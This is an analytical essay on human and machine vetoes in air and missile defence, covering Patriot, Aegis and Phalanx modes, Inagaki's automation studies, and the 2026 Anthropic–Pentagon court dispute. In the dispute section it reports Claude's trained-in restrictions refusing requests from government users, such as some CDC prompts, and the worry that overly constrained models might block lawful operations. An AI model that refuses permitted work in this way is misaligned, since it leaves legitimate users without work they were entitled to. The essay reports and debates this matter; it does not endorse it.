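# Human and Machine Vetoes in Time-Critical Military Systems

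## What a veto is and how much time it allows

Air and missile defences find, track and shoot down incoming aircraft, missiles and shells. Some can do all of this without an order from a person, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. For example, a warship's radar might pick up a fast object low over the water, heading straight for the ship. The defence computer classes it as an anti-ship missile, and a console shows that the gun will fire in a few seconds unless the operator stops it. If the operator stops the gun and the object is a missile, it may destroy the ship, but if the object is a friendly jet with a dead radio, letting the gun fire will probably kill the pilot.

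A human veto is a person's power to stop an action that a machine will otherwise carry out, for example with an operator's stop button. A machine veto is a machine's power to block or refuse an action that a person has ordered. The veto window is the time between the machine announcing an action and the last moment at which anyone can stop it.

That window can be very short. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) collects published figures on 28 air defence systems. It reports that several short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper naval gun and the Russian Pantsir-S1, take around six seconds to go from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The longer-range Russian S-400 takes nine to ten seconds. The veto window must be shorter than these response times, since the radar and computer use up part of the time before there is anything to announce. A missile flying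 at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, covers 1.8 kilometres in six seconds.

These numbers come from manufacturers' marketing, press reports and similar open sources, and Bode and Watts treat their own entries as indicative. The numbers also describe how fast the machine can act, which may differ from how long the crew has known about the track. Still, the US Navy's ship-systems command, NAVSEA, describes close-in weapons (the last layer of a ship's defence) as made for threats seconds from impact, with automated responses faster than human reaction. Taken literally, that description leaves no time for a veto.

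When the window closes also depends on the weapon. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, reports that an operator can abort a missile in flight. The window for a Patriot missile therefore stays open for a while after launch, while a shell can only be vetoed before it is fired.

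### What silence means

Engineers usually place such arrangements on a ten-level scale that goes back to Thomas Sheridan. Most later work cites the version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, narrows them down, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in whether it informs the person afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person.

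Parasuraman and colleagues applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a single system can sit at several levels at once. An air defence system, for example, may track targets with no human help but still need a person to fire its weapons.

Level 5 is an approval rule, under which the machine acts only if a person says yes, while level 6 is a veto rule, under which it acts unless a person says no in time. If the operator doesn't respond because they are distracted, confused, dead or still thinking, the machine does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6.

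Inagaki (2017), in *Automated Driving*, compares two designs for a car that is driving itself and about to hand control back to the driver. In the level 5 design, the automation switches off only after confirming that the driver has taken over. If the driver has fallen asleep, the car keeps control and brings itself to a low-risk state. In the level 6 design, the automation switches off after ten seconds unless the driver vetoes the handover, so if the driver is asleep, nobody is then in control. Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, ranks the level 5 design as less risky.

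The order reverses for Inagaki's messages about the emergency manoeuvre itself. At level 5, the driver must push a button to get the manoeuvre. At level 6, the car begins it within ten seconds unless the driver objects, so a sleeping driver is better off with the veto rule. Neither rule is therefore always the more cautious one. The choice depends on whether wrongly acting or wrongly doing nothing is worse, and in missile defence either can kill people.

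Inagaki's version of the scale adds a level, 6.5, at which the machine tells the person what it is about to do and then does it, with no time for a veto. A level 6 system works the same way in practice if its veto window is shorter than a person's reaction time.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers more often describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) follows the Pentagon's usage. A person is "in the loop" when the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon can engage targets by itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it. A person is "out of the loop" when the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human intervention. The approval rule roughly corresponds to having a person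 in the loop, and the veto rule to having a person on the loop.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" match the approval rule and the veto rule only roughly, because writers define them differently. Bode and Watts count a system that picks its own targets and then waits for approval as "on the loop", since the person is only reacting to the machine's choice. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a paper for a NATO-affiliated air power centre, Cowen and Williams (2021) instead describe a user with complete control to start or stop the automation as "in the loop", and a user who controls only its planning as "on the loop". The operator of the warship's stop button would be classified differently under the two definitions. Cowen and Williams also use the older terms "management by consent" and "management by exception", which match the approval rule and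 the veto rule much better.

Bode and Watts argue that at machine speed an approval rule can collapse into a veto with a time limit. The two still differ when the operator freezes, because a system that needs approval won't fire without it. But at that speed the operator may approve without thinking, and the rule guarantees only that a person pressed something, not that they had grounds for pressing it. The US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons conceded something similar in a statement quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020), saying that an operator who reflexively approves whatever the system recommends exercises little, if any, judgment.

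### When person and machine disagree

Final authority is the power to decide the outcome when the person and the machine disagree. The table shows the four possible combinations for a single radar track, assuming the machine has no veto.

| Machine's output | Person's judgement | Under the approval rule | Under the veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Fire | The weapon fires, provided the yes comes in time | The weapon fires, even if the person stays silent |
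| Fire | Hold | The person prevails, even by staying silent | The person prevails only by saying no within the veto window; otherwise the machine prevails |
| Hold | Fire | The person prevails if the weapon has a manual firing control | The same |
| Hold | Hold | No shot | No shot |

The two rules produce different results only when the person answers late or not at all. This is why the argument over vetoes is much sharper for time-critical systems, whose task fails if action is delayed by seconds or a few minutes, than for something like a bombing plan that a staff can study overnight.

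The rows with a disagreement also involve different powers. When the machine is set to fire and the person wants to hold, the person needs a veto on firing. When the machine holds and the person wants to fire, the person needs a veto on holding fire, which in practice means the power to order a shot the machine has not proposed. People tend to discuss only the veto on firing, perhaps because it comes with a countdown. If the machine has classed a real missile as harmless, it shows no countdown, and the operator has to notice the mistake unprompted before the missile arrives.

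### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot switch modes

A console setting often determines which rule applies. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists three long-serving American systems, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. All three can also run with a person deciding whether to fire.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that ships use against missiles that have got past their other defences. In automatic mode it detects, evaluates, tracks and engages a target, then assesses whether the target has been destroyed. The U.S. Navy says no other deployed close-in weapon can do all of this by itself. In manual mode the system only recommends firing, and the operator fires the gun. An override also lets the operator break off an engagement.

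Aegis is the US Navy's combat system for defending ships against aircraft and missiles at longer range. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that Aegis and Patriot have an automatic mode for raids large enough to overwhelm human operators. He adds that crews can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the same airspace.

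Patriot is the clearest example of the two rules. Hawley writes that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator halts it. Crews can also prevent any shot by putting the launchers on standby, but if the system is still in automatic mode, returning a launcher to ready can set off an engagement.

With its launchers on standby, a Patriot in automatic mode operates under something like an approval rule, except that the "yes" is an order to ready the launchers, which a crew may give without meaning to fire. We therefore can't tell from the position of the switch which rule the crew thinks it is working under. Official descriptions can be just as ambiguous. Bode and Watts quote a British minister who told Parliament in 2014 that a person must authorise weapons release on Phalanx. This could mean that a person must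 approve each shot, or that someone authorised the switch to automatic.

The automatic modes exist to handle heavy load as much as to act quickly. Armed Forces Journal's *appropriate autonomy* points out that a salvo of missiles can exceed what human operators can handle. An operator who could judge one track in the time available may not be able to judge ten. Patriot's history fits this explanation. When the Army first fielded the system in 1984, Hawley recounts, its guidance told units not to use automatic mode because the software coped badly with ambiguous situations in crowded airspace. In the 1991 Gulf War, engaging Iraq's ballistic missiles was too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley complains that the mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence what the system does short of stopping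 it.

### Errors and blocks

A defence system can fail by not engaging a real threat, which is a miss, or by treating something harmless or non-existent as a threat, which is a false alarm. Hawley describes a pure case of a false alarm from Iraq in 2003: a Patriot unit's system reported a ballistic missile where there was none, and investigators later traced the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. (The engagement that followed destroyed an American fighter, one of the shootdowns that bear on how well people overrule machines.)

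A veto on firing helps only when the alarm is false. It saves an aircraft that was mistaken for a threat, but if the target is a real missile, it turns a correct detection into a miss. Judging whether a veto is worth having therefore requires knowing how often operators stepped in on false alarms, not just how often they stepped in. The same holds for a machine veto. A computer that refuses a person's order to shoot may be protecting an airliner, or it may be leaving the ship undefended because its software has misidentified the target.

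A machine veto can be a hard block, which a person cannot override, or a soft block, which a person can override by taking a deliberate extra step. Suppose a launcher's software refuses to fire into a corridor that airliners use. If no order from the crew can change that, the block is hard, and final authority over the corridor lies with the software and whoever set its limits. If the operator can turn a second key and fire anyway, the block is soft, and the operator keeps final authority but loses a few seconds. In a six-second engagement, those seconds may be all the time available, so a soft block can have the same effect as a hard one.

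A machine veto also differs from a machine merely declining to attack, because the term applies only when the machine blocks an attack that a person has ordered. Work describes search weapons that compare whatever they find with a library of approved targets and do not attack if there is no match. This is not a veto, because nobody has ordered an attack on that particular object.

There are four competing views on who should have final authority in these systems. The first is that a person should always make the final decision, and should be able to stop any shot the machine is about to take. The second is that the machine may act if time runs out and no person has answered. The third is that the machine may stop an attack but never start one. The fourth is that a chance to veto is not enough without meaningful human control, which requires people to understand a weapon well enough, and have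 enough time and power over it, to be answerable for what it does.

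## The case for giving people the last word

Supporters of human-centred automation want machines to do as much of the work as is useful, but with a person able to overrule them at any point. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, traces the idea to David Woods in 1989 and Charles Billings in 1997, who both studied how pilots work with automation. In Inagaki's wording, "the human must be maintained as the final authority over the automation". The machine may still inform, warn and advise the person, and carry out orders.

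Airliners carry two systems built this way, which do nearly all of the sensing and calculating but leave the pilot to move the controls. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, works out whether one of them is a threat, and picks a climb or descent that will keep the two apart. The pilot then flies the manoeuvre or, if sure that the advice is wrong, ignores it. The ground proximity warning system sounds its most urgent alarm 20 to 30 seconds before the aircraft would hit terrain, and the pilot then pulls up.

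In missile defence, the principle allows an automatic mode as long as the operator can halt it. It also allows a loud warning that the target looks like an airliner. It rules out a hard block and any soft block the operator has no time to override.

### What designers cannot foresee

A machine that refuses an order is following a rule that someone wrote, usually years earlier. Inagaki's main reason for not fully automating systems is that designers cannot foresee every event a system will meet in its lifetime. Operators have to finish the design on the spot by handling whatever the designers left out.

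An Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse in 1994 because of a gap like this. It was testing how the autopilot coped with an engine failure. While both engines were running and the aircraft was climbing at 6,000 feet a minute, the autopilot had calculated how to level off at 2,000 feet. With one engine cut to idle, the aircraft could climb at only 2,000 feet a minute. The autopilot kept raising the nose to regain the calculated rate, and the nose reached 31.6 degrees because that mode had no limit on pitch. The captain disconnected the autopilot too late to recover.

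The crash only partly supports the argument. The designers had left out a limit, and a person needed the power to step in. But the captain had that power and used it, and the aircraft still crashed, because the crew didn't understand what the autopilot was doing until it was too late. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that people handle surprises better than software.

In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, makes that claim for ground combat. A child crouched by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos thinks telling these apart takes judgement that software lacks. However, Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, where much of air and missile defence takes place. The argument is therefore weaker for a warship's gun than for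 an infantry platoon. It still has some force in air defence, since the Patriot unit in Iraq in 2003 mistook radar interference for a missile.

### Deciding and answering for the decision

A commander has the power to make a decision and has to answer for it. In August 2009, Ramos's platoon was twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated an enemy in the same place, so Ramos gave permission to fire. The shots hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

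Software can't be held responsible for a decision. If a ship's computer refuses to fire and the ship is lost, the captain, the programmers and the officials who wrote the specification all had a part in the refusal, but none of them decided on it that day. The captain can say the computer refused, the programmers can say they met the specification, and the officials can say they never imagined this attack.

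I think this is a good argument against refusals for which nobody is responsible, but it doesn't rule out every machine veto. An admiral could sign an order that prevents every ship's launcher from firing into a certain airliner corridor, and then answer for the consequences. Armed forces already bind their commanders in advance through rules of engagement. With a soft block, the responsibility is even clearer, because the officer who overrides it has plainly chosen to fire.

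### No time to appeal

When an official refuses an officer's request, the officer can ordinarily take it to someone more senior. In a six-second engagement there is no time for that, so a refusal is final even if nobody meant it to be.

Inagaki describes a fatal conflict of this kind in the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300-600R at Nagoya. During the approach, the pilot accidentally selected the go-around mode, in which the autopilot climbs away from the runway. The pilot still wanted to land and pushed the nose down, but the autopilot's control logic treated the push as a disturbance and moved the stabiliser to cancel it. The autopilot was in effect a soft block, which the pilot could override by cancelling the mode. The pilot knew which mode was on but didn't follow the procedure for cancelling it, and the aircraft stalled.

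A fairly accurate machine veto can also do harm if most of the orders it checks are sound. In an invented example, one in every 1,000 orders to fire is aimed at the wrong target, and the veto stops 90% of wrong orders and 1% of right ones. Over 1,000 orders, it would stop about one wrong shot and ten right ones. If one order in ten were wrong, it would stop 90 wrong shots and nine right ones. The case against a machine veto therefore depends partly on how often people give bad orders, and also on how much harm each kind of error does.

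### Who writes the refusal rule

Whoever decides what a machine will refuse also decides what every commander using it can order it to do. If that person works for a private company, the company gains some power over military operations. This worry was central to a 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also said publicly that the Pentagon,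 not private companies, makes military decisions.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would not accept the two limits. At a meeting on February 24, he said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it, and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

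Anthropic and Hegseth could both claim to be defending human authority. Anthropic's weapons limit would have stopped the military from using Claude to kill without a person deciding, while Hegseth wanted no outsider to have a say in how the military fights.

### Contract limits, off switches and refusals

Hegseth's phrase "veto power" could refer to three different things.

A contract limit is a promise by the user, not a machine veto. The California court found that Anthropic's limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model. If an officer broke the contract, the contract itself would not stop the software, and the company could only object afterwards.

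A vendor with an off switch can stop a system while people are relying on it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the government's four-page justification, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, which would give someone outside the chain of command a human veto. But Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government largely backed away from Michael's claim.

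A refusal by the model is a machine veto. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The California court describes one instance from 2025, when the ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. This is evidence that a vendor's training can block a government user, but it involved a health agency that had time to resolve the problem.

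The worry about private power applies most strongly to refusals trained into a model, because a commander can't inspect a model's training the way they can read a contract. In the California case, the government raised the concern that Anthropic's products might contain undisclosed guardrails, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare.

The two sides also reportedly discussed a hypothetical missile attack, but this remains unconfirmed, and the California court's account doesn't mention one. The closest thing in that account is a declaration in which Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon, at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of its limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

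If Michael's account is right, the arrangement would have been useless against an incoming missile, since nobody could have got the company's permission in time. But the limits were only contractual, so the model would still have worked without permission. An officer would have had to choose between breaking the contract and not using the model.

### What the courts decided

On August 27, the California court struck down one of the two designations. Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and gone beyond the statute. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different AI supplier.

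On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one under a broader law, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no kill switch, but the majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

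Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law, but the two courts differed on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views, while the majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

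On October 13, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

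The appeals court majority's opinion supports the view that a vendor's restrictions can threaten a commander's authority even if the vendor means well. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues from the government's side that when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses, the forces relying on it can't be sure what will work.

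Anthropic's lawyer said the government can decline to buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That option protects a commander's authority if the military finds the model's restrictions before buying it, but it doesn't help an officer who discovers one during an attack.

The dispute is much less relevant to a veto that the military writes for itself. If a navy programs its own launchers not to fire into an airliner corridor, it uses power it already has over the captain and gives none to a company.

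### The ban on outside off switches

On June 5, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The memorandum also tells national security agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability to prevent use of" an AI system that American forces depend on. The same clause covers disabling or degrading such a system, or materially modifying it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

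The clause forbids vendors from holding an off switch. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, former National Security Agency official Nguyen says the clause settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully be used for. Nguyen thinks Congress should set those limits.

It's less clear how the clause applies to refusals. A refusal that a company trained into its model could count as a capability to prevent use, but a refusal rule that the military wrote could not, since the military is neither a commercial entity nor an adversary. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be "steerable" and "controllable", but a machine veto could meet both requirements if the government chose the rule and could change it.

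The memorandum is firmer about responsibility. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which excludes machines, and it holds commanders accountable for keeping the use of AI lawful. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports this emphasis on human accountability and notes that experts from both parties have argued for it for years. But Horowitz doubts that everyone will trust this White House to put it into practice.

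### When the person is wrong

The main objection to giving people the last word is that they make mistakes and sometimes order crimes. A commander with final authority can accidentally fire on an airliner or order an attack on a village.

Supporters can reply that there are other ways to stop bad orders. The machine can warn the commander. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed what happened in 2009, without taking the decision away. Other officers can object, and soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. Courts can punish whoever gave the order. These safeguards leave the decision with people, who can explain themselves and change their minds.

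This reply is strong when there are hours to spare, as with a planned bombing raid, but much weaker when there are only seconds. Courts act afterwards, and the threat of a trial won't prevent an honest mistake. A second officer can help only if they see the same information and have time to speak.

Warnings are faster but still take time. Inagaki reports that TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, advises pilots 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point of approach, and pilots are supposed to respond within five seconds. A close-in naval gun would leave almost no time for a warning, though a Patriot operator may have longer.

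People may also ignore a good warning. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after TCAS directed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but both descended.

When there are only seconds to act, the usual safeguards against a bad order may fail, and so may any appeal against a bad refusal. Human-centred automation has no general solution to this problem. Inagaki accepts that automatic action may sometimes be essential even in aviation, giving the example of a ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft. The system first warns the pilot to pull up. If the pilot does so hard enough, the computer does not intervene, but if the pilot doesn't respond, the computer takes control and flies the manoeuvre.

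This is a narrow exception to the principle. The computer takes over only after the pilot has failed to respond, and a pilot almost never wants to hit the ground. An order to shoot down an unidentified aircraft is different because it may well be right.

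## The case for letting the machine decide when time runs out

A fighter's ground collision system takes control only when the pilot has not responded and the ground is seconds away. Inagaki sees this as an example of situation-adaptive autonomy, in which final authority moves between person and machine as circumstances change. The principle that people must always have final authority is, Inagaki writes, "not always right from the viewpoint of systems safety".

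Supporters of this view need only think that the better decision-maker depends on how many seconds are left, not that machines have better judgement than people. In missile defence, this view implies a veto rule for the last part of an engagement.

### The aborted take-off

Inagaki's main example is an aircraft gathering speed for takeoff when an alert indicates an engine failure. Below a speed called V1, the pilot should stop. From V1 onwards, there may be too little runway left to stop, so the pilot should take off on the remaining power and then make an emergency landing. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions.

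The rule is simple, but Inagaki (2003) writes in *Adaptive Automation* that the pilot has one or two seconds to apply it. In that time, he or she must notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms similar to those of an engine failure, and the alert itself may be false.

Inagaki's mathematical model compares the expected loss from each way of deciding, which is the average damage once an alert has sounded. The damage can come from running off the end of the runway, stopping for no reason, or taking off wrongly and having to dump fuel and land again. The model also includes pilots who hesitate because they can't tell whether the alert is true, and who then follow a fixed policy of either trusting or distrusting it.

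The results depend on when the alert comes, as Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, sets out:

| When the alert comes | Who can start stopping before V1 | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot or machine | The pilot |
| Just before V1 | The machine, or a pilot who doesn't hesitate | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Only the machine | Depends on the situation |
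| Later still | Neither | The machine |

The third row shows that the choice between pilot and machine depends on more than reaction time. Only the machine can stop the aircraft in time there, yet it isn't always the better choice, probably because the alert may be false and a prompt response to a false alert is still a mistake. In the last row, the right move is to keep going whether or not the engine has failed. The machine needs no judgement to do that, while a confused pilot may still try to stop.

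Clearer instructions help the pilot but may not be enough. The usual message, "Engine failure", means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. In the model, replacing it with "Go" or "Abort" makes the pilot as good as the machine in the last phase. Inagaki and two colleagues tested this in a simulator of a twin-engine aircraft. The clearer messages helped people decide correctly, but some still ran off the runway when they had full authority. Nobody did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off once it was too late for a person to stop.

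This is good evidence for giving a machine one narrow power at one well-defined moment, but it applies only partly to missile defence. A missile defence crew also has a deadline, the last moment at which an interceptor can reach the incoming object, but the right action at that deadline still depends on what the object is. The ship should fire at a missile but not at an airliner. No speed or distance determines the right action the way V1 does, so the crew is never quite in the last row of the table. It is closer to the middle rows, where the answer depends on how reliable the alert is and how bad each mistake would be.

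### Who switches the machine on

Human-centred automation allows an automatic mode that the crew turns on when it needs help, but a crew in difficulty may be too busy to turn it on. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who observed in 1988 that someone with enough spare capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without one.

The laboratory evidence that Inagaki reviews is mixed. In one experiment, when workload could rise suddenly, letting the computer decide when to use automation worked better than letting people decide. In another, tired people were less likely to switch the automation on when they were supposed to. But in a third, people managed resources more efficiently when they controlled the switch themselves. These were general multitasking exercises, not air defence, though a missile raid would also raise workload suddenly.

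A veto window also takes up the operator's attention. Inagaki describes a simulation of operators dealing with a leak at a nuclear plant, in which a veto rule gave the shortest expected time to finish the job. But letting the computer act first and inform the operators afterwards put less mental load on them.

### When the person has not acted

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, make the argument more generally. In their case alpha, a driver hasn't braked although the car in front is slowing sharply, and the computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. In case beta, the driver is doing something dangerous and the computer might block it.

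With a warning, the probability of preventing the accident is:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

The vertical bar means "given that". U means that the situation is unsafe, and "U", in quotation marks, means that the computer classes it as unsafe, so P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer recognises a real danger. NA means that the driver is taking no action, and "NA" means that the computer registers this, so P("NA"|NA) is the probability that it detects the driver's inaction. IA means that the driver initiates the necessary action, and P(IA|warning) is the probability that the driver does so when warned.

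Automatic braking needs only the first two steps, so its probability of preventing the accident is:

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Automatic braking always does at least as well as a warning at preventing the accident, because multiplying a number by a probability can never make it larger. Both formulas assume that the computer's errors about the traffic are independent of its errors about the driver, and that the warning or the brakes work when triggered.

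The same sums apply to a defence system, here with invented numbers. Suppose that the system recognises 95% of real threats and detects 99% of the cases in which its crew has not responded, and that the crew acts in time on 60% of correct warnings. If every shot hit, then out of 100 missiles that the crew had not responded to, the ship would stop about 56 by warning the crew (100 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.6) and about 94 by firing automatically (100 × 0.95 × 0.99).

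Automatic action also gives a computer more time to judge. A computer can reduce its false alarms by collecting more data and deciding as late as possible, but Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a late warning leaves the driver less time to react. Automatic brakes don't have to allow for that reaction time. Similarly, a weapon that fires by itself doesn't have to leave time for a crew to respond to a warning, so it can spend a few more seconds identifying its target.

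Inagaki also reports computer simulations of a car whose driver relied too heavily on its cruise control. Crashes were significantly more common when the car only sounded an alert than when it braked by itself, either at once or after giving the driver a chance to respond. The simulated drivers became less vigilant as the automation kept working, so the result mainly shows what would happen if real drivers did the same.

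People may accept this kind of help more readily than one would expect. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers accepted automatic braking well, though they were more reluctant to let the machine stop them changing lanes. But the computer in those experiments never made a mistake. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, called such systems necessary for safety but said it wasn't obvious that people would accept them.

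### Twenty harmless tracks

The comparison so far covers only real threats. Inagaki and Sheridan also calculate the probability that the computer intervenes when the situation is safe (S). That probability, P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA), is the same for a warning as for automatic braking. However, a needless warning annoys the driver, while needless braking may get the car hit from behind.

Their model doesn't include how rare real threats are, which matters a great deal in air defence. Suppose that the same invented system wrongly classes 2% of harmless tracks as threats, and that only one in every 1,000 tracks the crew leaves unattended is a real threat. For every 1,000 such tracks, the system would fire on about 20 harmless ones (999 × 0.02 × 0.99) and have a 94% chance of stopping the one real threat. About 95% of its shots would be at harmless tracks.

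A warning would sound for the same 20 harmless tracks, but the crew could decline to fire. If they wrongly fired after one in ten of these warnings, they would shoot at two harmless objects instead of 20. Per 1,000 tracks, automatic fire would stop 0.38 more real threats than warnings would, but it would also cause about 18 more wrongful shots. Automatic fire is therefore better only if missing a real threat is at least about 47 times as bad as firing at something harmless. A captain might accept this if the harmless tracks were mostly seabirds and radar clutter, but not if they were airliners.

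The same software looks much better in a raid. If half of the 1,000 unattended tracks were real missiles, automatic fire would stop about 470 of them and warnings would stop about 282. The extra 188 interceptions would come with about nine more wrongful shots. This is a strong argument for an automatic mode that crews use during raids and turn off in quiet airspace.

A false-alarm rate also doesn't capture how the harm from needless braking differs from that of a needless missile. The driver can release the brakes and carry on, and most needless stops hurt nobody. A missile that hits an airliner kills everyone aboard, none of whom agreed to rely on the system. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest letting the driver take control back from a machine that has acted wrongly. This helps with braking because a car takes time to stop, but nobody can recall a shell after it has been fired.

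Inaction is also harder to interpret in air defence than in driving. A driver who doesn't brake behind a rapidly slowing car has almost certainly missed something, but an operator who doesn't fire may have looked at the track and decided to hold. A computer that only checks whether anyone has pressed the firing button can't distinguish a decision to hold from a missed threat. Operators may also be most likely not to respond to ambiguous tracks, which are probably the ones the computer misclassifies most often. The false-threat rate among tracks that get no response could therefore be well above the system's average. A stop button helps because an operator who has decided to hold can press it, but an operator who is still unsure may run out of time.

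Inagaki also does not want machines to treat every silence as permission. When a self-driving car hands back control, Inagaki (2018) still prefers the approval rule to the veto rule. The approval rule leaves a silent driver with a working car.

### Deciding in advance

Inagaki argues from a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, that a machine may act without an order to save lives if the operator has approved such actions beforehand. A Boeing 757 was heading into mountains at night when its ground warning sounded. The pilot immediately pulled up and applied maximum thrust, but forgot that the speed brakes were still out from the descent, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki thinks automatic retraction of the brakes could have prevented the crash, and finds it hard to imagine anyone wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust together.

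The military version of this view extends prior approval from speed brakes to weapons. In *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Eric Wesley, a retired US Army lieutenant general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, imagine a commander sending an autonomous system to attack enemy armoured vehicles. The commander limits the system to one hour and a defined area, and sets the rules of engagement, what counts as a valid target, how confident the system must be before it fires, and how to abort. The system records everything it does.

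Wesley and Poynton argue that a person has already judged where, when and against whom to use force, and under what law. They doubt that having an operator click "approve" in the final second adds much, and write that the click may become "a ritual". The operator may have been awake for 18 hours, be under fire, and have no time to check the machine's work independently.

Proponents also compare people and machines on accuracy. A retired general recalled that the army could consider tank gunners ready for battle once they correctly identified 80% of the vehicles on a set of flash cards. He contrasted this with experimental algorithms that scored about 98.8% on recognition tasks. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the tests may have been different and neither took place on a battlefield. Even a 1.2% error rate could be serious if most of the vehicles in an area were civilian. If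 that rate applied equally to civilian vehicles, a system would misidentify 12 of every 1,000 it examined.

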